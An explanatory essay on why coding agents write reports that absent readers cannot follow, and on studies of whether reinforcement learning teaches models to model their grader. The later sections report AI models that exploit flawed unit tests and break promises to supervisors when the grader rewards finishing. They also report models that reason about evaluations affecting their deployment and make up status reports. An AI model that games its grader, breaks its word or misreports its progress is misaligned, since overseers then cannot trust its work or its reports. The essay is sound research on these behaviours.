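In 2026, many programmers complained about the reports agents wrote on their work. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from its author's sessions. Agents used the phrases "3-submission backtest budget" and "end-of-episode parallelization", and the author had to ask what they meant even after following the work. They called the same thing "the report" in one line and "the document" or "the deliverable" in the next. They also seemed to assume that the reader had seen every command and its output, although the author admits this is only an impression.

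Another programmer says in Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026) that she can no longer follow the titles and descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Louis Abraham sorted pull request descriptions on GitHub into eight groups by their wording. One group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, according to Gruber (2026), who attributes the pattern to Claude. These figures don't measure how many people find those descriptions hard to read.

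People have nicknamed this style "Claudish". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a program that translates it into ordinary English. He says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that most of the odd words are real technical terms, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", which Claude borrows from many fields and packs into short statements about complicated relationships. Each term may be precise, but few people know the vocabulary of all those fields. Readers who spend a lot of time with coding agents learn the style, and Deng has caught himself saying "byte-identical".

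Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to an earlier version of its leading model, that after many commands the model can write text that is hard to follow. The faults it lists include chains of arrows, too much technical detail and references to thinking that the user never saw.

### "10, not 5"

A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a mistake that shows the problem clearly. Suppose that an agent and a user are writing a report on a new piece of software. The draft says the software will save 5 hours a week. The user notices that the agent subtracted the 5 hours of weekly maintenance twice from a gross saving of 15 hours, and asks for a correction. The agent changes the sentence to:

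> The software will save 10 hours a week, not 5, because that calculation subtracted the maintenance time twice.

The user who found the mistake and a colleague comparing the two drafts will both understand this. But a manager who opens only the finished report will wonder who said 5 and which calculation the sentence means. For the manager, the agent should have written that the software saves 15 hours a week and needs 5 hours of maintenance, for a net saving of 10.

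The commenter had seen this happen with both Claude Fable and GPT-5.5, and later found a real example in code. A note for other programmers had said that only the first step of a program was working. After finishing the rest, the agent rewrote the note to say that all eight steps run. The new note is true, but it sounds odd to anyone who doesn't know that only the first step used to work.

These mistakes have the same structure as a conversation in FANToM. The manager didn't see the draft while the 5 was in it, just as Kailey didn't hear the others discuss the dog because she was out getting coffee. A model that does well on FANToM would probably answer correctly if asked whether the manager knows about the 5. If the agent would also answer correctly, it has the same weakness as the models that knew Mary couldn't see the mold but judged her as if she could. Researchers could check by asking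 the agent that question right after it writes the sentence.

### Possible causes

The LessWrong post suggests several reasons why agents write this way but includes no experiments to test them. Nobody appears to have tested any of them in isolation.

According to the post, the language models that grade agents in training often read the entire run. A judge that has seen the first draft understands "10 hours, not 5" and might give it 0.8 for acknowledging the correction, but give a plain "10 hours" 0.7. If GRPO compares just these two, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the confusing sentence gets an advantage of +1 and the plain one gets −1. A judge that had read only the finished report might score them 0.5 and 0.7, which would reverse the advantages.

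If this is the cause, a model whose judge sees only the final message should explain itself better than one whose judge sees the whole run. The difference should be greatest after long runs, when a judge who saw the whole run knows much more than the user. This could also be why the agent uses labels without explaining them, since the judge saw it invent them, but it wouldn't explain why the agent prefers terms like "load-bearing".

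This explanation would also put less of the blame on RLVR in the strict sense. A unit test's result doesn't depend on the agent's report, but a judge that already has all the information may reward the agent for leaving things out.

**Writing for other agents.** Agents now send instructions to other agents and write summaries for themselves when a conversation gets too long. The post suggests that this has made their prose easier for language models to follow than for people. If so, a fresh copy of the model should understand a final report that confuses an experienced programmer, even though neither has seen the run.

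This fits the compressed style that Deng describes, because another copy of Claude knows the same technical terms. It fits "10, not 5" less well, because an agent that receives instructions often hasn't seen the earlier work either. Practice in writing for such an agent should teach a model to include the missing background.

Developers may be rewarding reports for qualities other than clarity. The post also blames faulty rewards for agents that exaggerate their results or omit contrary evidence. If so, both unclear writing and exaggeration should change when developers correct the reward. But almost any fault in a model could be due to some mistake in its rewards, so this explanation is hard to test until someone specifies which reward is wrong and how, for example that the judge scoring the reports has too much context.

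An agent may not know whether the user is watching every command or has gone to bed. It will then sometimes repeat what the user already knows and sometimes leave out what the user needs. It should do much better if told how closely the user is following.

Software can make this uncertainty worse. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to a later model, explains that some products hide the output of commands. Unless the developer tells the model about this, it may run a command to show the user something that never appears on the user's screen. The model then has a false belief about what the user knows, but this mistake isn't evidence that it reasons badly about other people. The "10, not 5" mistake is some evidence of that, because the agent had every reason to expect that the finished report would have readers who had never seen the draft.

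More than one of these explanations could be right. To isolate the effect of what the judge is given, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks. The judge for one copy would get the whole run, and the judge for the other would get only the final message. People who hadn't seen the work would then read both agents' reports and answer questions about them.

### Judges who know less

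Another commenter proposes a judge that sees only a random fragment of what the agent wrote, so that every passage has to make sense on its own. This judge would probably catch "10, not 5", because the fragment wouldn't show which calculation the phrase refers to.

But it would also punish normal writing. A report can define a term on its first page and use it on its third, and a judge who saw only the third page might count the term as unexplained. The agent could then learn to redefine its terms in every paragraph, when users already complain that agents write too much. Giving the judge the complete final message and nothing else would avoid this problem and match what an absent user gets.

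One way to train a strong model to explain its work is to reward it when a weak model understands the explanation. A third commenter objects to this choice of judge because weak models misunderstand things in different ways from people who lack context. A small model may lose track of a long sentence that any programmer can follow. An experienced engineer may be baffled by even a short sentence if it uses a label from somebody else's session.

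Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions a small verifier could check were also easier for people to check, which is some evidence against this objection. But the problems were school mathematics, and both the verifier and the people could see the full problem, so missing context was not what made solutions hard to check.

A strong model with no access to the run might be a better stand-in for an engineer who has just joined a project. It would flag a reference to a draft it hadn't been given. But it might not flag Claudish, because it can interpret all the borrowed terms and might guess the meaning of an invented one. One commenter offered plausible readings of all the post's examples, taking "3-submission backtest budget" to be a limit on how many tests the agent could run. A phrase isn't good writing just because a reader can work it out, so some of the judges would have to be people,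 at least to check that the model's judgments agree with theirs.

Rewarding clarity also does not ensure honesty. Another commenter points out that when the truth is unwelcome, a clear falsehood may score as well as a clear account of the facts.

### Fixing the problem with an instruction

Anthropic recommends adding a few paragraphs of instructions to Claude Fable 5's prompt. The instructions allow the model to write terse notes between commands, but tell it to write its final summary for someone who saw none of the work. The summary should start with the outcome and explain each thing the model needs from the user as if it were new to them. It must not use arrow chains, stacks of hyphenated words, or vocabulary and labels the model developed while working.

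Anthropic says this reduces the problem but gives no measurement. Another instruction in the same guide tells the model to check every claim of progress against the output of a command. In Anthropic's tests, that instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports.

The other evidence is users' impressions. The blog post *Pairing with AI #2* describes instructions for Claude Opus 5 based on Simplified Technical English, a standard for writing aircraft repair manuals. After a few days, the programmer who wrote the instructions reported that Opus 5 had become intelligible and no longer invented jargon or switched between synonyms. A commenter on LessWrong says they get much better results by asking models to look up a guide to the relevant kind of writing before they start.

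If a few paragraphs do fix the fault, the model must already be able to write for an absent reader, but its training hasn't made it do so by default. That would fit several earlier experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged Mary much more fairly after being reminded what she knew, and GPT-4.1 played the inspection game about as well as people once it had to predict the employer's move. Developers would then need to elicit the ability, which is usually easier than teaching it.

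But Anthropic's instructions include both information about what the reader has seen, which the model may not have known, and a list of specific habits to avoid. A model can follow the list, for example by not using arrows, without thinking about its reader. An experiment could separate their effects by telling one group of agents only that the reader saw none of the work, and giving another group only the style rules.

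"10, not 5" would be a good test case because it contains no arrows, invented labels or shorthand, so the agent can fix it only by working out that the reader never saw the 5. A rule about corrections might not help either. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 comments on its own corrections more than earlier models did, and suggests telling it to mention only those that affect the user's code, conclusions or decisions. A change from 5 hours to 10 could easily affect a decision, so an agent that applied this rule to the document would leave the sentence unchanged.

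### Later models

Newer versions of Claude seem to have improved in some ways. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 uses little unexplained jargon, although its sentences can be longer and its paragraphs denser than Fable 5's. Testers at the technology publication Every found its explanations easier to follow, but it still often went over the length they asked for.

Models still leave out context that readers need. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long tasks, and its final message sometimes covers only the last step. That might be enough for someone who had followed the whole task, but a user who has just come back would not find out what happened. Anthropic's remedy is to ask for a recap that makes sense to someone who reads only the final message.

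Software may again be part of the cause. The model writes short notes between commands, but by default developers' programs receive them as empty blocks, so the user may never see these updates. Anthropic advises developers to check for this before they change the prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Fable 5.2, the newest version, still sometimes writes few updates during long runs and may start work without describing what it is about to do. Anthropic doesn't say which training changes altered the later models' writing, so we can't tell from the improvement in jargon which of the proposed causes was right.

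## Whether models learn to model their grader

If reinforcement learning gives a model a sense of any audience, that audience is most likely the grader. A grader scores every attempt during training, while the people who will later read the model's work, such as a manager reading a report, are not involved.

### Programs and judges

Some graders are simple to model. A program that checks an answer for the age of Shawna's father gives 1 for "45" and may give 0 for "forty-five". It has no beliefs, so a model only has to learn its rules. A language model acting as judge might give one correct explanation 0.9 and another 0.6. Its scores reflect preferences that another model can learn to predict. For example, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *RPRA* that such judges tend to favour certain lengths and styles.

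Training rewards correct guesses about both kinds of grader. Suppose a coding task requires a list of names "in order", and the hidden tests check for alphabetical order. If a model sorts alphabetically in four of eight attempts and by date in the other four, GRPO gives the alphabetical solutions an advantage of +1 and the date-sorted ones −1. Over thousands of tasks, training strengthens whatever helps the model guess which solutions will pass the tests.

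If the tests nearly always require alphabetical order, the model can learn to sort alphabetically without representing the grader, let alone a mind. The SocialRL buyers may similarly have learned to open low whoever was selling. If the convention varies from task to task, the model benefits from working out what the tests will check. A fixed habit and an inference can produce identical answers, but if the model's belief about the grader changes, only the answers based on inference should change with it.

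### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test several models. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so earning high reward doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking.

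To teach models what a grader prefers, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned them on invented news articles, memos and papers, about 4,600 for each claim. Some of these documents describe a grader that gives Python code higher scores for list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list) than for ordinary loops. The documents never show a model responding to this preference, so there is no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be a poor test, because a model might disbelieve them or realise that someone was testing it.

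A model that then writes more comprehensions may still not be following the grader, because it may have inferred that users like them too. In a preliminary experiment that had this problem, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions.

The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with somebody else. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the opposite. The measure is

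$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions when the model believes the grader prefers them, and p₂ is the share when it believes users prefer them. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The logarithms give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where the share has little room to change, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4 and one from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36.

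Højmark and colleagues also used preferences about quotation marks and error handling. The competing parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. To check the method, they trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The measure usually identified which of the three a copy had been trained to please. But the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

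They then tested four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all from before its safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, while the balance between users, leadership and EU law changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of agentic programming exercises.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. In the other set, their preferences are swapped. The model then has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, although it can't complete its task without breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

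| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so it did not learn to do this from the documents. The main change was that it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar contrast between the checkpoints.

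In one hand-picked chain of thought, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's policy and then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that the tests would fail. This prediction about a program does not require attributing beliefs to anyone.

The most direct evidence about RLVR comes from two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. The tests had a flaw that let the models pass without doing the work properly, and both learned to exploit it. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems. These are the differences in the use of comprehensions, in percentage points, before and after RLVR:

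| Model | Average over all conflicts with the grader | Grader against users |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

So a reward from a program can make a model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, even when the belief is about something unrelated, such as coding style. But this training rewarded cheating, so RLVR with sound tests might have a smaller effect. Researchers could measure the difference by training a control copy on the same tasks without the flaw.

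The o3 result comes from a single training run. Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, which would amplify any existing preference for the grader. The small changes in the other conflicts don't fully rule this out, since a model with equally weak preferences for satisfying users and following EU law would show no gap however well it had learned what each requires. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and found that none accounted for the rise.

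Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum summary of the study, quotes similar findings from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. The awareness seemed to be mostly a passive belief that the work would be graded. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. This fits the suspicion that some of Claude's odd style comes from writing for graders.

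The same commenter suggests that models learn about tests and examiners in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthens these concepts whenever they help earn reward. If so, reinforcement learning would be drawing out an existing model of the grader more than creating a new one.

### Whether this is just ordinary inference

Researchers at OpenAI use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. They found that metagaming increased during o3's reinforcement learning, even on a test where the model's reasoning did not get much longer.

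One objection to treating metagaming as a special behaviour is that any capable language model infers what process produced its input in order to work out what the text means. Suppose a teacher sets a problem without saying how she will mark it. She may want her students to consider whether she expects to see their working, or to think only about the problem. They have to think about her to tell which, even if she wants them to think only about the problem. On this view, metagaming is careful reading, and calling it special reflects what researchers expected the model to ignore.

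This is a good objection to the definition, and OpenAI's researchers accept part of it, since they describe metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. But the objection is no reason to doubt that models model their graders. If anything, it implies that every capable model does so when there is a grader to infer.

Ordinary inference also doesn't explain the results of changing beliefs. A model that thought about the grader only to understand a request would have no reason to satisfy the grader once it knew that the user wanted something else. One of OpenAI's comparisons also suggests more than ordinary inference. In both versions of a test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version a high score would block its deployment, and in the other a low score would. Over training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version that penalised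 high scores, although the model had the same information about where the text came from in both.

The objection is more persuasive as a warning against generalising from tests to everyday use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though the true rates may be higher because these figures cover only what the models wrote out. Training between o3's late checkpoint and its release also lowered the rate from 54.9% to 2.7% on one test but raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% on another.

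### Predicting a judge's score

In April 2026, Ashley and colleagues tested more directly whether models can anticipate a judge. They gave 11 models of 0.9 to 120 billion parameters questions on medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and undergraduate subjects. Before answering, each model had to predict whether a judge would rate its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, used criteria that the prompt did not include.

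The larger models, and especially the reasoning models, often predicted well without any training for the task. The smallest usually did no better than guessing. But three of the five reasoning models had learned by imitating R1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

A model can do well on this test without considering the judge. The judge had any reference answers that came with the questions and marked answers down for errors, so much of the task is knowing whether one can solve the problem. A strong model can also do well by always predicting "great", which was the most common grade for GPT-OSS-120B on four of the five sets of questions and for Llama 4 Scout on all five. A weak model that always predicted "great" would score poorly.

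Ashley and colleagues also gave each model a "report card" listing its most common grade on each set. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 55 percentage points, but a model could achieve that just by repeating the grade on the card.

The result for Llama 3.3 70B is more surprising, because the judge was another copy of the same model. The report card raised Llama's accuracy at predicting the verdicts on factual questions by 67 points, so without the card it was right at most about a third of the time. This may be partly because the judge compared all 11 models' answers side by side, while Llama could not see the other models' answers when making its predictions. Still, having the same weights as the judge was evidently not enough to predict its verdicts.

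Anticipating a reader requires a more detailed prediction. A writer who expects an explanation to be received badly has to work out which sentence the reader won't follow, and what the reader would need to know to follow it. Predicting a bad reception because the question is difficult doesn't help with either.

### From graders to human readers

Skill at predicting a grader could plausibly carry over to people. A model that has learned to consider what the tests will check may be only a small step from considering what a customer will understand. But graders differ from most readers. They often have the answer already, and some see the whole run that produced it. Their standards also stay much the same over many attempts, so a model can learn them by trial and error, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover could with its verifier. A model has less chance to do this with a particular customer,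 for whom it may write only once.

The o3 checkpoints provide some evidence against carry-over. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to care more about everyone's preferences, it should have shifted toward users' preferences over the invented EU law, but the balance between the two barely changed. This evidence is weak because the experiment measured whose preference the model followed, not how well it understood each one, and because a preference for loops is very different from a gap in someone's knowledge.

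None of these experiments tests whether a model can attribute a false belief to a grader. Suppose a judge's answer key wrongly gives the age of Shawna's father as 54. A model might predict that the judge will reject 45 because the judge believes the answer is 54. But it could make the same prediction about a program with the same key without attributing any beliefs to it, just as it can say where the chair appears in an out-of-date photograph.

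A better test of carry-over would use two accounts of a server failure, one written for engineers and one for customers. Both groups would read both accounts and answer questions about them. Models from before and after RLVR would predict which account each group understood better. A model that only recognised good writing would choose the same account for both groups and get half the predictions right.

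The models would make similar predictions about two language-model judges with different scoring instructions. If RLVR improved predictions about the judges but not about the people, the skill would be specific to graders. If both improved, researchers would still need to compare the model with a control copy rewarded only for format. They could then ask each model to write to a customer about the failure, with no mention in the prompt of what the customer knows, and check whether the model used its earlier predictions.
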